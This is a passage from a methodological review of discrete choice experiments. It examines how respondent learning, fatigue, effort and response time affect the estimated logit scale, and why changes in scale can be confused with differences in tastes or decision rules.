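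The scale fell from the first half to the second in only one of the 18 comparisons, by 6%. In Bradley and Daly's Dutch train survey, the same calculation without the warm-up question gives a second-half to first-half ratio of 0.57. Many of the individual scale estimates are imprecise, so the small increases are weak evidence of learning. But a general decline anywhere near as steep as Bradley and Daly's would be easy to see.

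Comparing halves may hide a later turning point. In the second Australian city, the ordinary logit's scale was highest at task 12 and averaged 9% lower over the last four tasks than over the previous four. The drop may be due to chance, since it did not appear among the Sydney commuters, but a longer survey might have shown a clearer decline.

Allowing the scale to vary had almost no effect on willingness to pay. In the first Atlanta sample, the value of travel time went from $11.45 to $11.44 per hour. No value of travel time changed by more than about 4% in any sample, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Random order helps explain this, because it keeps the noise from falling mainly on particular attributes.

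### Constants and coefficients that change with position

A fall in estimated scale can be mistaken for fatigue, as the Danish non-commuters show. In the ordinary logit, their scale fell from 1 in the first task to 0.35 in the second. A large share of them had chosen the option on the left in the first task. The model represents this habit with a constant, an amount of utility that an option receives regardless of its attributes. The constant was so large in the first task that travel time had no significant effect on the choice. It shrank rapidly afterwards, so respondents paid more attention to the attributes even as their choices became harder to predict.

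In some of the other samples, constants also mattered more in early tasks. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may simplify the first task by choosing the first option. Early answers can therefore look consistent without containing much information about tastes.

Other coefficients also changed. In eight of the nine samples, a separate model for each position fitted significantly better than a model in which only the scale varied. British respondents gave more weight to time, cost and safety as the survey went on, but the three weights grew by different amounts. People in the third Atlanta sample became more sensitive to tolls and travel time. Hess and colleagues interpret such trends as possible value learning, though they describe most of the variation as random. Chance alone is unlikely to explain all the trends, because 15 of the 49 parameters they tested had a trend significant at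 the 5% level, whereas chance would produce two or three.

### Results from other surveys

The earlier studies that Hess and colleagues review differ on the direction of the change. They include experiments by Brazell and Louviere (1996), Adamowicz and others (1998), Phillips, Johnson and Maddala (2002), Holmes and Boyle (2005), Bateman and others (2008), Raffaelli and others (2009), and Bech, Kjaer and Lauridsen (2010), and the Chilean route survey by Caussade and others. In *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, Savage and Waldman compared online and mail responses to questions about high-speed internet service.

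| Study | Tasks and format | Change in scale |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes and Boyle | 4 tasks | higher in the fourth task than in the first |
| Adamowicz and others | 8 tasks, 3 options | none |
| Phillips and others | 12 tasks | lower in the second six |
| Caussade and others | choice between routes | rises over the first nine tasks, then falls |
| Raffaelli and others | 16 tasks, 5 options | learning dominates over the first ten |
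| Bateman and others | 16 tasks | lowest in the middle, highest in the last task |
| Campbell and colleagues | 16 tasks, 3 options | slightly lower in the last four tasks |
| Bech and others | 5, 9, 13 or 17 tasks, online | compared with 5 tasks, higher with 9 and slightly lower with 17 |
| Brazell and Louviere | 96 tasks | rises, then falls |
| Savage and Waldman | online or mail | falls online, stable by mail |

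Several of these studies suggest that learning comes first and fatigue later, but they differ on when the change occurs. Hess and colleagues cite a study by Hu in which the scale peaked after six tasks. Bateman and others found almost the opposite pattern, with the most reliable answers at the end.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about what a single study found. According to Hess and colleagues, Brouwer and others found that scale rose over five tasks. Campbell and colleagues report that respondents in that experiment said they felt more certain over time, but that neither the coefficients nor the error variance changed significantly.

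Health surveys also give mixed results. In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, error variance increased over three batches of tasks, which the researchers interpreted as fatigue. Their test also narrowly rejected equal preferences across the batches, so the differences between batches may not be due to noise alone.

*Balancing the rota*, a more recent survey of nurses' preferences for shift patterns, found that task position had a small effect over 12 tasks. Adding a linear trend improved the fit, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 23.7 for one parameter. Allowing separate trends for different attributes added two more parameters but raised the statistic only to 24.4. Nurses seemed to become more averse to losing whole weekends, while their preferences about pay and night work stayed fairly stable. The researchers could not tell whether the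 nurses had become surer of their preferences, grown tired or started to answer strategically.

Some health researchers now routinely include task position in their models. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* let the scale depend on each task's place in a Dutch survey. The resulting values represent answers from the middle of the survey better than those from either end.

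### What an average path conceals

All the scales in the tables above are averages over respondents. Castelein and colleagues, whose survey of 18 choices between meals came up earlier, assumed that each respondent can take a different path through three phases. In the first phase, respondents are still learning and answer at random. In the second they answer according to their tastes, and in the third they are tired and answer at random again. Respondents can start in any phase, and between tasks they either stay in the same phase or move to the next one.

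In the first of their three groups, an estimated 17.4% of respondents started in the learning phase and stayed there for about five tasks on average. Among those answering accurately, about 0.3% became tired after each task. These estimates imply the following shares:

| Task | Still learning | Answering accurately | Tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 81% | 1% |
| 9 | 3% | 93% | 3% |
| 18 | 1% | 94% | 5% |

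About 7% of people answer at random at task 9 and 6% at task 18, so the average scale would hardly change over the second half of the survey. But about half of those answering at random at task 9 are still learning, whereas nine in ten at task 18 are tired. More practice questions might help people who are still learning, but they would make the survey longer for those who get tired.

This model fitted the first group's answers better than a model with a separate scale for each position, and it used 13 fewer parameters. It also had a lower Bayesian information criterion than the model with constant scale (21,446 against 21,559), which the model with separate scales did not. Differences between people therefore seem to matter more than the average change in scale over the sequence.

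The groups also differed in the information they received. The first saw a simple label showing whether a meal was healthy. The second saw calories, saturated fat and sodium, with an explanation of healthy levels, and the third saw the same numbers without an explanation. The estimated share who started in the learning phase was 17% in the first group, 22% in the second and 27% in the third, so clear information may reduce the need for practice. The estimated chance of becoming tired after each task also rose, from 0.3% to 0.4% and 0.5%, though these estimates are less certain.

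The model doesn't allow for gradual learning, or for a respondent to regain concentration after losing it for two questions. A respondent whose tastes change during the survey may also appear to answer at random at first, because the model compares every answer with one fixed set of tastes.

Campbell and colleagues allowed tastes to change as well. They asked 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland about rare fish in Lough Melvin, a lake on the border. Each of the 16 tasks offered two conservation schemes, paid for through higher taxes, and the option of doing nothing. In a model that assumed everyone changed in the same way over the tasks, the scale was about 12% lower in the last four tasks than in the previous four, which suggests mild fatigue.

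They then fitted a model with several classes of respondent. About 66% had stable tastes and stable error variance, 17% changed their tastes, and 18% changed their error variance. Contrary to the expected pattern, the last group's choices were much less noisy at the start and at the end than in the middle. Their estimated scale in the first eight tasks was around 15 times as high as in the middle, which implies almost no noise in those early choices. Perhaps these respondents used a simple rule in the early tasks, or their unusual tastes appeared as consistency in the model.

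Campbell and colleagues count a difference between the early and middle tasks as learning, and a difference between the middle and late tasks as fatigue. They conclude that most of the people who changed showed both, but this doesn't mean these people's scale rose and then fell. Castelein and colleagues object that the model divides the survey at the same points for everyone. The model therefore can't show when a particular person changed.

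Allowing for these differences raised the estimate of what respondents would typically pay to save one species, from about €25 in the simplest model to about €40 in the final one. Hess and colleagues found almost no effect on willingness to pay, but in that comparison they allowed only the average scale to vary, not the tastes.

*Time-evolving psychological processes over repeated decisions* (2019) examined three psychological experiments with much longer sequences, in which participants repeated a simple task, in one typical case more than 800 times each. Performance changed over time, but here too people differed considerably in the size and direction of the change.

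### Why the results conflict

A fixed task order can produce a trend in scale without any learning or fatigue. In the health survey by Jonker and others described earlier, attribute overlap raised the scale by a third. If every respondent saw the tasks with overlap last, the scale would appear to rise over the survey. Hess and colleagues doubt that most earlier studies randomised the task order, which would have avoided this problem.

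Researchers can also ask the same questions twice. The Finnish study *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* used two identical sequences of four tasks and compared consistency between them. In a study cited by Campbell and colleagues, Carlsson and Martinsson gave the same tasks early to some respondents and late to others, and found neither learning nor fatigue. A drawback of asking the same person twice is that they may remember their earlier answers.

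*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) proposes a formal test of whether attribute effects depend on task position in surveys that assign attribute levels at random. The test measures how strong this dependence is and compares it with what would be expected if position made no difference. A significant result shows that the effects changed during the survey, but a change in either scale or tastes could produce it, so the test alone does not establish fatigue.

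Even when tasks appear in random order, an answer may depend on the options in earlier tasks. For instance, a very cheap scheme may make later ones look expensive. Tired respondents may also stop answering. If the least consistent respondents leave, the average scale rises even though nobody who stays has become more consistent.

How people take the survey may also matter. Savage and Waldman found that answer quality declined only online. Respondents may be more distracted at a computer, but the people who agree to answer online may also differ from those who return a paper survey. Hess and colleagues note that people who complete a survey on their own may tire sooner, but can also choose a convenient time. They saw no obvious link between the survey method and the pattern of scale in their own data.

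It is not clear whether familiarity with the good should increase or reduce learning. In Atlanta, the two samples with more regular travellers showed more learning in the ordinary logit than the other sample, although people who know the good well have less to discover about their preferences and might be expected to learn less. Hess and colleagues suggest that familiar questions may be less tiring, which would make learning easier to see.

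The number of tasks in a survey limits which patterns researchers can find. With four tasks, they may detect early learning, but they can't detect fatigue that begins after the tenth task. Bech and others gave different respondents different numbers of tasks, so they measured the effect of the survey's total length rather than the effect of a task's position within it.

The first task also makes a poor baseline if people treat it differently. In all three of Castelein and colleagues' groups, the noise rose from the first task to the second before it began to fall. They suspect that some respondents tried hard on the first task and then stopped trying. By the final task, the standard deviation of the error was 22% to 47% lower than in the first. The first task would therefore suggest fatigue if compared only with the second, and learning if compared with the last.

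### How long a sequence can be

The best evidence on scale comes from the meal survey, which had 18 tasks. Together with the surveys of 15 and 16 tasks that Hess and colleagues analysed, it gives little reason to expect a large average decline in scale over up to 18 tasks when researchers shuffle them. Czajkowski and others also found learning in a longer sequence.

In an American experiment, 4,921 people recruited online each made 30 choices between two hypothetical presidential candidates with randomly assigned attributes. A candidate's party changed the probability of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first task, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. The effect of education in the same tasks was 19, 15 and 14 points. If the scale had fallen to a third of its original level, as in the Dutch train survey, both effects should have shrunk by more than half. Hardly anyone dropped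 out, so the result can't be due to tired respondents leaving. But the respondents were experienced, paid survey takers answering questions about a familiar subject, and the averages may again hide differences between people.

Other long surveys provide less evidence about the effect of a task's position. In the Peruvian survey analysed in *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation*, 983 people completed 34 tasks, and a model with varying scale fitted much better than one with constant scale. But the survey mixed different types of task, so the better fit does not by itself show that people became tired. The methods guide *Discrete choice experiments* reports some evidence that noise and dropout increase as the number of tasks approaches or exceeds 20. It also suggests practice questions, because the first few tasks may be noisier too.

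Brazell and Louviere's experiment with 96 tasks is the longest in this literature, and one experiment is not enough to establish when fatigue sets in over so many tasks. The participants who made more than 800 decisions were repeating simple laboratory tasks, so their results don't show when fatigue sets in for choices between options with several attributes.

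## Respondent effort and response time

Effort is the attention a respondent decides to give a task. Ability is how well the respondent chooses for a given amount of attention, and difficulty is how much attention the task requires. Someone who picks the worse of two apartments may have skimmed the question, may be bad at weighing rent against commuting time, or may have faced a comparison most people would get wrong.

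Gabaix and Graeber (2024), in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, treat thinking as a kind of production, with mental effort as the input and a good decision as the output. In their model, performance is 0 for someone who doesn't think at all and 1 for someone who chooses perfectly. In between, it is

performance = (L/C)^(1−α)

where L is effort, C is the complexity of the problem, and α sets how quickly the returns to effort diminish. In their illustration, C is 100 and α is 3/4. An effort of 10 then yields a performance of 0.56, and an effort of 50 yields 0.84. If C doubles, the respondent needs twice the effort to do equally well. Performance depends only on the ratio L/C, so an analyst who sees only the choices can't tell a lazy answer to an easy question from a diligent answer to a hard one.

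### Ability and the effort budget

In *Rational Choice under an Imperfect Ability to Choose*, De Palma, Myers and Papageorgiou (1994) modelled a person who can't compare all the ways of spending their money at once. The person starts from their current spending and keeps adjusting it towards higher utility, making larger errors the lower their ability to choose. If their ability is perfect, the model becomes the standard economic one, in which people always find the best option. Swait and Adamowicz point out that in this theory, people with identical tastes can choose very differently because their abilities differ.

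In Swait and Adamowicz's model, each person has a limited budget of effort, B, to divide among all the choices they face:

E₁ + E₂ + … + E_K ≤ B

Respondents spend more effort where it is likely to gain them more utility. A diner may think harder about the main course than about which cola to drink with it, because a mistake about the cola matters little. Respondents to a survey about apples also have to divide their attention between the survey and everything else they have to decide that day. The scale in each task is then a function of both effort and complexity, μ(E, H).

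This also means that able people are not necessarily consistent respondents. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that education and income may affect the total effort people have available, but that richer people may choose to use theirs elsewhere.

They left effort out of their estimated model because researchers can't observe it, and they considered response times and respondents' own reports weak substitutes. Their estimate of how complexity affects the scale therefore combines the extra errors that harder tasks produce at a given level of effort with the effect of any extra effort those tasks attract.

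### Can difficulty make choices more consistent?

In 1987 the marketing researchers Keller and Staelin proposed that people make better decisions as a situation becomes more complex, up to a point. According to Swait and Adamowicz, added complexity at first leads people to try harder, but beyond some level their effort no longer keeps up with the complexity and their decisions get worse.

A small model shows what this requires. Suppose the better of two options is worth 2 units more than the other, each unit of effort costs 0.1, and the scale equals effort divided by complexity. A respondent who weighs the gain in accuracy against the cost of effort would choose as follows:

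| Complexity | Effort | Scale | Share choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.82 | 97% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.44 | 95% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1.03 | 89% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 82% |
| 8 | 3.8 | 0.48 | 72% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

As complexity increases, effort rises and then falls until the respondent gives up and guesses, but consistency falls throughout. Accuracy takes more effort in a more complex task, so respondents settle for less of it. Consistency can rise with complexity only if something else changes too. The stakes may be higher in the more complex task, or respondents may answer easy questions carelessly and start to concentrate when a question looks demanding.

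Several studies found that the scale rises and then falls as the number of options increases, which fits Keller and Staelin's proposal better than the evidence on entropy does. The fitted entropy curves had the opposite shape. In four of the data sets, though, noise fell steadily as entropy rose, and Swait and Adamowicz suggest that greater effort could explain this.

Difficult tasks can also lead people to avoid choosing. Swait and Adamowicz cite experiments by Tversky and Shafir and by Dhar in which some people faced with hard comparisons postponed the decision or kept the default. A respondent who ticks "no change" in every task makes almost no effort, yet their answers are perfectly consistent.

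### Rational inattention

The theory of rational inattention goes further and derives the logit formula from the effort of paying attention. Christopher Sims introduced it in macroeconomics in 2003, and Matějka and McKay extended it to choices from a set of options in 2015. *Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention* (Turlo, Fina and colleagues, 2025) explains how to apply it to options with several attributes.

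The theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty, using the entropy formula from earlier, and charges a price λ for each unit. Suppose a tenant knows that one of two apartments is better by an amount g but not which one, and considers both equally likely. With no attention, the tenant is right half the time. To be right with probability p, the tenant has to reduce the entropy of their beliefs from ln 2 to −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The best p therefore maximises

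gp − λ[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The first term is the expected gain and the second is the cost of attention. At the maximum, one more unit of p adds as much gain as cost:

g = λ ln(p / (1 − p)), so p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/λ))

This is the two-option logit with a scale of 1/λ, so the scale halves when attention takes twice the effort. The randomness comes from the tenant's incomplete reading of the task rather than from preferences the researcher didn't observe.

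Matějka and McKay's general formula also allows for expectations:

P(i) = P⁰(i) exp(Vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰(j) exp(Vⱼ/λ)

Here P⁰(i) is the probability of choosing option i before the person has looked at anything that takes effort to process. If it is the same for every option, it cancels out and the model is an ordinary logit. If the person would choose option 1 four times out of five on first impressions, P⁰ adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log odds of option 1. A higher λ shrinks the effect of V but not this advantage, so people who find it harder to process information rely more on what they expected to see.

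Turlo and colleagues distinguish simple attributes, which people take in at once, from complex ones that require effort. In their main example, a car has a list price that is easy to read and a discount with complicated eligibility rules. If the list price is very high or very low, a buyer can decide without checking the discount, but if it leaves the buyer undecided, the discount is worth checking. Effort therefore depends on the options in the task, even for the same person and the same λ. In some tasks the buyer may not consider certain options at all.

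In this theory, lower effort can reduce the coefficient of the discount while leaving the coefficient of the list price mostly unchanged, which a single scale can't describe. Turlo and colleagues describe work by Brown and Jeon on health insurance that uses this difference to detect inattention. A dollar of premium and a dollar of expected medical bills cost the customer the same, but the premium is much easier to see. Customers who react less to the medical bills than to the premium are probably not processing all the information about the bills.

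Researchers can't identify λ from choices alone, for the same reason that they can't identify the scale. Turlo and colleagues note that the data identify only the ratio of payoffs to information costs. λ may also vary with experience, ability, and details such as print size. Measuring effort therefore requires information beyond the choices, and response time is the easiest to collect.

### Response time in the scale function

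Online surveys can record how long each respondent takes. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different styles, different times*, note that researchers have associated fast survey answers with low motivation. If that is right, the scale should rise with response time, which an analyst can test by adding response time to the scale function.

Haaijer, Kamakura and Wedel (2000), in *Response latencies in the analysis of conjoint choice experiments*, similarly let response times determine the size of the errors in a probit model, which resembles the logit but has normally distributed errors. This improved the model's fit and its predictions of choices they had set aside, even without the response times for those choices.

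*Are Fast Responses More Random?* (Börger, 2016) used an online survey about the effects of an offshore wind farm in Britain. Respondents who took longer paid attention to more of the attributes, according to both their own reports and their choices, which suggests that response time reflected effort. Longer response times raised the scale, but with diminishing effect, and extremely long times lowered it. These effects remained when Börger controlled for respondents' stated certainty. Response time had no systematic effect on estimated welfare values, though the estimates were more precise for slower respondents.

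For *The link between response time and preference, variance and processing heterogeneity*, Campbell, Mørkbak and Olsen (2018) asked 592 members of a Danish internet panel to choose between jars of honey in 12 tasks. The average respondent took five minutes in total, or 25 seconds per task, but total times ranged from less than a minute and a half to 28 minutes.

Taste, noise and shortcuts may all vary with response time, so they estimated 90 models with different combinations of the three. The models allowed for up to three sets of tastes, up to three levels of scale, and a group that never considered the standard jar. They also divided respondents by total time into between one and five groups of equal size. Campbell, Mørkbak and Olsen then averaged the results, giving more weight to models that fitted better. With five groups, they obtained:

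| Total time (minutes) | Scale below the reference level | Scale above it | Extra value of Danish honey (kroner per jar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4–3.1 | 19% | 10% | 31.0 |
| 3.1–3.9 | 24% | 4% | 30.7 |
| 3.9–4.7 | 19% | 5% | 25.8 |
| 4.7–6.0 | 23% | 8% | 27.4 |
| 6.0–28.4 | 28% | 4% | 23.5 |

The slowest respondents made the noisiest choices, and the fastest were the most likely to have a high scale. Slow respondents were also slightly more likely to ignore the standard jar (8% against 6% of the fastest), although leaving out an option should save time. Campbell, Mørkbak and Olsen suspect that many slow respondents were distracted or doing something else, but the survey recorded only the time between clicks, so they could not distinguish this from time spent thinking.

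The pattern in the table is weak. The share with a low scale rises and falls from group to group, and with the sample split into only two groups, it was 18% in the faster half and 17% in the slower half. The model with the best balance of fit and simplicity also used only two groups. The results are good evidence against treating all fast respondents as careless, but they don't establish that noise rises steadily with response time.

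Murwirapachena and Dikgang, in *The Link Between Response Time and Choices in Choice Experiments*, found no effect of response time when they compared fast, average and slow responses to a face-to-face survey about water-saving technology. Respondents answered on electronic devices, and an interviewer's presence may have kept them from rushing or getting distracted.

### Careless, easy or practised

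The results conflict partly because response time depends on more than effort. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) lists many laboratory experiments in which people took longer over closer decisions. It also cites evidence from outside the laboratory that journal editors take longer over papers of borderline quality, and that people who answer an online survey question quickly tend to approve more strongly of their answer. In Gabaix and Graeber's experiment, problems that were more complex under their model took more time and produced larger errors.

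A fast answer can therefore mean that the respondent didn't care, that the question was easy, or that the respondent had learned how to read such questions. Carelessness lowers the scale and practice raises it, but an easy question may not affect it if the model already accounts for the large difference in utility between the alternatives.

The model often misses part of the difference in utility between the options. Suppose it estimates the same tastes for everyone, and a tenant who hates commuting sees an apartment next to the office. The tenant chooses it immediately and would do so every time, but the model predicts similar probabilities for each apartment. Adding response time to the scale function will then improve the fit, because the quick response indicates that this tenant had a clear favourite. The estimated effect of response time on scale would therefore partly reflect tastes.

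Hancock, Hess and colleagues, in *An integrated choice and response time decision field theory model*, separated differences between people from differences within each person's answers. They used decision field theory, in which a person's preference for each option builds up while they deliberate. In three data sets, people who took longer on average seemed more consistent. But each person's own fast choices were typically more consistent than their slow ones. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true:

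| Respondent | Task | Time | Share choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | easy | 8 seconds | 85% |
| Hasty | hard | 16 seconds | 60% |
| Careful | easy | 20 seconds | 95% |
| Careful | hard | 40 seconds | 75% |

The careful respondent is slower and more accurate in both tasks, and both respondents are faster and more accurate in the easy task. Across the four rows, time and accuracy are almost unrelated. An analyst who put raw response time into the scale function would probably conclude that response time doesn't matter.

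The solution is to compare like with like. To find out whether a respondent made less effort than usual, an analyst can compare their time in one task with their times in tasks of similar length and difficulty. The comparison should also allow for position, since respondents generally speed up as they go through a survey. One way to do this is to model the logarithm of response time as

ln t = respondent's usual speed + effect of the task + effect of position + remainder

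and put only the remainder into the scale function. A negative remainder means that the respondent answered faster than they usually do in such a task at that point in the survey. This removes many of the differences due to easy questions, practice and fast readers. It doesn't remove personal near-ties, such as two apartments that only this tenant finds equally attractive, and it can't identify distractions. A very long pause says little about how much attention the respondent paid.

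Single response times are also unreliable. *Response time and decision making*, based on an online experiment site with tens of thousands of users, describes response time as so variable that clear results require hundreds of people answering the same question. A survey with 12 tasks provides only a few comparable times for each respondent. These times may show how effort affects the scale on average, but they are a poor basis for discarding individual answers. In an earlier survey of anglers, Campbell, Mørkbak and Olsen looked for thresholds for answers that were too fast or too slow, and concluded that they could not justify dropping anyone.

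An experiment can avoid some of these problems by varying the cost of time. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) modelled a person who weighs the quality of a decision against other uses of their time, and predicted that a higher cost of time leads to faster and worse choices. In their laboratory experiment, they randomly varied that cost while people chose between two lotteries. In such a design, faster answers in the high-cost group can't be due to easier questions or more practised participants.

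### Self-rated difficulty

Researchers can also ask respondents how hard a task was. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* reports such ratings from a study of health risks that was suspended before it was finished. The ratings reflected limits on respondents' mental resources as well as features of the task, so the same task could be harder for one person than for another.

Difficulty ratings don't measure effort. A respondent who reads only the price may find every question easy, even if the same questions exhaust someone who tries to weigh all seven attributes. Choices can also become more consistent without being rated easier. In the Dutch health survey with overlapping attributes, using colour to highlight the differences made choices more consistent, but respondents rated the tasks as slightly less easy.

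People may also use a rating scale differently, so that one person's 5 is another's 3. Gabaix and Graeber avoid this by asking people in which of two tasks they have already done it was harder to get close to the best answer. They turn these comparisons into a complexity score for each task, much as the Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons between items into strengths. To make scores comparable between experiments, they include the same two sums in each one, such as 7 + 53 and 7 + 53 + 394 + 7,893. The method measures perceived complexity rather than effort, but an analyst who knows how complex a task seemed can better judge whether a fast answer was suspicious.

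### Effort late in a survey

A limited effort budget doesn't by itself explain why the scale would fall over a survey. If all the tasks are equally hard and important, respondents do best by spreading their effort evenly. Suppose the scale is proportional to effort, and a respondent who spreads it evenly picks the better of two options 90% of the time. If the respondent instead put in 50% more effort in the first half of the survey and 50% less in the second, accuracy would be 96% in the first half and 75% in the second, an average of 86%.

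Even if respondents have a fixed amount of effort to give, their effort can still decline if they misjudge how to divide it. They may put too much into the first few questions if they don't know that there are 16. A respondent who knows that a question is the last can put all their remaining effort into it, which might be why Bateman and others found the most reliable answers in the last of their 16 tasks. Effort may also fall because respondents care less about the outcome, as commuters in the Stockholm bus survey may have done when they ranked the worst services.

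Response times can help narrow down the cause, provided the tasks appear in random order. If answers become faster while the scale stays the same or rises, practice is a likely explanation. If both time and scale fall, respondents are probably making less effort. If the scale falls while times stay the same or lengthen, respondents may be distracted, or fatigue may have reduced their ability to choose well even though they are trying as hard as before.

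If a survey puts the closest comparisons last, as the software in the Dutch train survey may have done, accuracy will fall even if respondents try harder. A lack of effort also doesn't explain why people deliberately vary their answers when they see the same lotteries several times.

The remedy for errors in late tasks depends on whether respondents have become less able to answer well or have stopped trying. Swait and Adamowicz suggest adapting the number and order of tasks to what each respondent is able and willing to do. Shorter surveys should help in both cases, while a bonus for accuracy should help mainly those who have stopped trying. Nobody knows which answer is right in an ordinary survey, so to test such a bonus, researchers could assign each option a value in advance, as Shubatt and Yang did. If the bonus restored accuracy in the late tasks, it would show that respondents were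 still able to answer well.

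## When a change in estimated scale is not a change in noise

Researchers who estimate a lower scale in late or complex tasks usually conclude that people chose more randomly there. That conclusion depends on five premises:

- The model describes utility equally well in both sets of tasks.
- Tastes are the same in both sets, and vary as much between people.
- People use the same decision rule.
- The tasks have the same content on average.
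- The same people answer.

Any of these can fail while the noise in each person's answers stays constant.

### Factors missing from the model

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, describe differences in scale as differences in how much factors outside the model affect people's choices, relative to factors inside it. Someone who cares a lot about a feature the researcher left out will have small coefficients for the included features, however carefully they choose.

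Suppose a survey describes apartments by rent, size and commuting time, and half the tasks also include photographs. Tenants like some photographs much more than others, but the model omits them. If the photographs add three times the variance of the original error, the error variance in those tasks quadruples and the estimated scale falls by about half. But the tenants are no more erratic, because if they saw the same apartments and photographs again, they would repeat their choices more often than in the tasks without photographs. A good photograph often makes one apartment the clear favourite.

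Tutz (2019), in *Modelling Heterogeneity*, discusses data on promotions to associate professor, in which the effect of published articles was about twice as large for men as for women. Factors missing from the model may have varied more among the women. Alternatively, promotion committees may have had firmer opinions about men than about women with the same record. Both explanations lead to the same formula, so the model's fit cannot show which is right.

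### Differences in taste

Suppose that option 1 is worth 2 units more than option 2 to half the respondents and 1 unit less to the other half. At a scale of 1, the first half choose option 1 88% of the time and the second half 27%. Option 1's overall share is 57.5%, which a model with the same tastes for everyone would represent as a difference of 0.30 units between the options.

The average gap is 0.50. If everyone had that gap, 62% would choose option 1. An analyst who knew the average but ignored the differences between people would conclude that the scale had dropped from 1 to 0.60, even though nobody's choices had become noisier.

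This could happen during a survey. Respondents who have never thought about a rare fish may all start with a gap of 0.50 in favour of protecting it. By the end, half may have discovered that they care a great deal and half that they would rather keep the money, which would make value learning look like fatigue.

Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, argue that how models treat unobserved differences between respondents helps explain why studies of learning and fatigue disagree. Using a survey about protecting Polish forests, they estimated a separate scale for each task in several kinds of model. According to the 2012 working-paper version, these ranged from a model with the same tastes for everyone to models in which tastes, scale or both varied between respondents for unobserved reasons. The measured learning and fatigue effects varied in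 size depending on which differences the model allowed, especially when the analysis used too few tasks. With only a few answers from each person, it is hard to distinguish unusual tastes from chance.

The transport surveys analysed by Hess, Hensher and Daly show the same sensitivity. In the British survey, an estimated rise in scale became a slight fall when the model allowed tastes to vary.

Analysts often check for equal tastes by testing whether two sets of coefficients differ only by a common factor, but passing this test is weak evidence that tastes are equal. Davis and colleagues simulated 5,000 people who cared about four attributes and 5,000 who ignored two of them and cared half as much about the other two. The second group's errors also had 1.8 times the standard deviation of the first group's, which alone would have given a relative scale of 0.56. The test found no difference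 in tastes, with a statistic of 0.02 against a 5% threshold of 7.81, and the model estimated a relative scale of 0.32. An analyst who interpreted this estimate as a difference in noise would therefore mistake much of the difference in tastes for noise.

The test is least informative when choices are very noisy, because coefficients close to zero are compatible with any set of tastes if the scale is small enough. In a real survey about marine conservation, Davis and colleagues picked out 68 of the 318 respondents because their answers looked random. This group also passed the test for having the same tastes as everyone else.

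### Random scale and correlated tastes

One response is to let both tastes and scale vary randomly between people and estimate how much each varies. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, conclude that this does not separate the two. A person with a high scale has large coefficients for every attribute, so differences in scale make the coefficients rise and fall together across people. But the same pattern appears if people who care more about travel time tend to care more about cost.

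The algebra is simple if scale and tastes follow lognormal distributions, which means that their logarithms are normally distributed. The data identify only products of scale and taste, whose logarithms are

ln(μβ_time) = ln μ + ln β_time

ln(μβ_cost) = ln μ + ln β_cost

If scale is independent of tastes, the covariance between these two quantities is

Var(ln μ) + Cov(ln β_time, ln β_cost)

The data can reveal this sum but not how to divide it. Hess and Rose illustrated the problem with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between two routes that differed in time and cost:

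| Distribution of tastes | Tastes correlated? | Random scale? | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | yes | no | 5 | −9,654.0 |
| Normal | yes | yes | 6 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal | no | no | 4 | −9,462.8 |
| Lognormal | no | yes | 5 | −9,326.5 |
| Lognormal | yes | no | 5 | −9,326.7 |

The last two models fit equally well, apart from small differences that Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error. The estimates imply a covariance of 3.44 in one model and 3.28 in the other. In the first model, all of the covariance comes from scale, while in the second it all comes from tastes.

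The first two rows show how an analyst could mistake a more flexible taste distribution for differences in noise. Adding a random scale to normally distributed tastes raised the log-likelihood by 307. This is not strong evidence that some people were noisier than others, because multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one also produces a more flexible distribution, with longer tails. The correlated lognormal model fitted better still, with one fewer parameter and the same scale for everyone.

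Data on more attributes can be slightly more informative. Five coefficients have ten correlations between them, and a model with random scale and otherwise uncorrelated tastes has only one parameter to account for all ten. Hess and Train explain that an analyst can test this restriction, but that passing the test shows only that the correlations are consistent with scale being their sole source.

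They give the example of households choosing efficient appliances. People who respond to rebates may also respond to cheap financing, while people who dislike borrowing may want rebates and ignore the financing. Differences in scale would add another positive correlation. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, a researcher cannot tell from the data how much each of the three contributed.

The argument concerns unexplained differences between people. Hess and Rose exempt the heteroscedastic logit, in which scale depends on measured causes such as task position, but they warn that this model's scale estimates can also reflect taste differences the model omits. Hess and Train make a similar point about models that combine measured causes with a random scale, including the one in Börger's study of response time.

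### Changes in decision rule

Respondents may also start to use the information differently. Suppose two apartments differ in rent and commuting time, and each difference is worth one unit of utility to a tenant. Early in the survey the tenant weighs both attributes. Later the tenant looks only at rent, with the same noise as before. The table shows how often the tenant picks the cheaper apartment, and what would happen if the tenant still weighed both attributes but the scale had halved:

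| Cheaper apartment is | Early tasks | Late tasks, rent only | Late tasks, half the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| closer to work | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| further from work | 50% | 73% | 50% |

In tasks where the cheaper apartment is also closer, ignoring the commute looks exactly like extra noise. The two explanations predict different choices only when the cheaper apartment is farther away. An analyst who kept the taste coefficients from the early tasks and let only the scale change would estimate a scale of 0.5 for the late tasks, even if the survey contained both kinds of task. The only sign of a mistake would be the poor fit in the second row.

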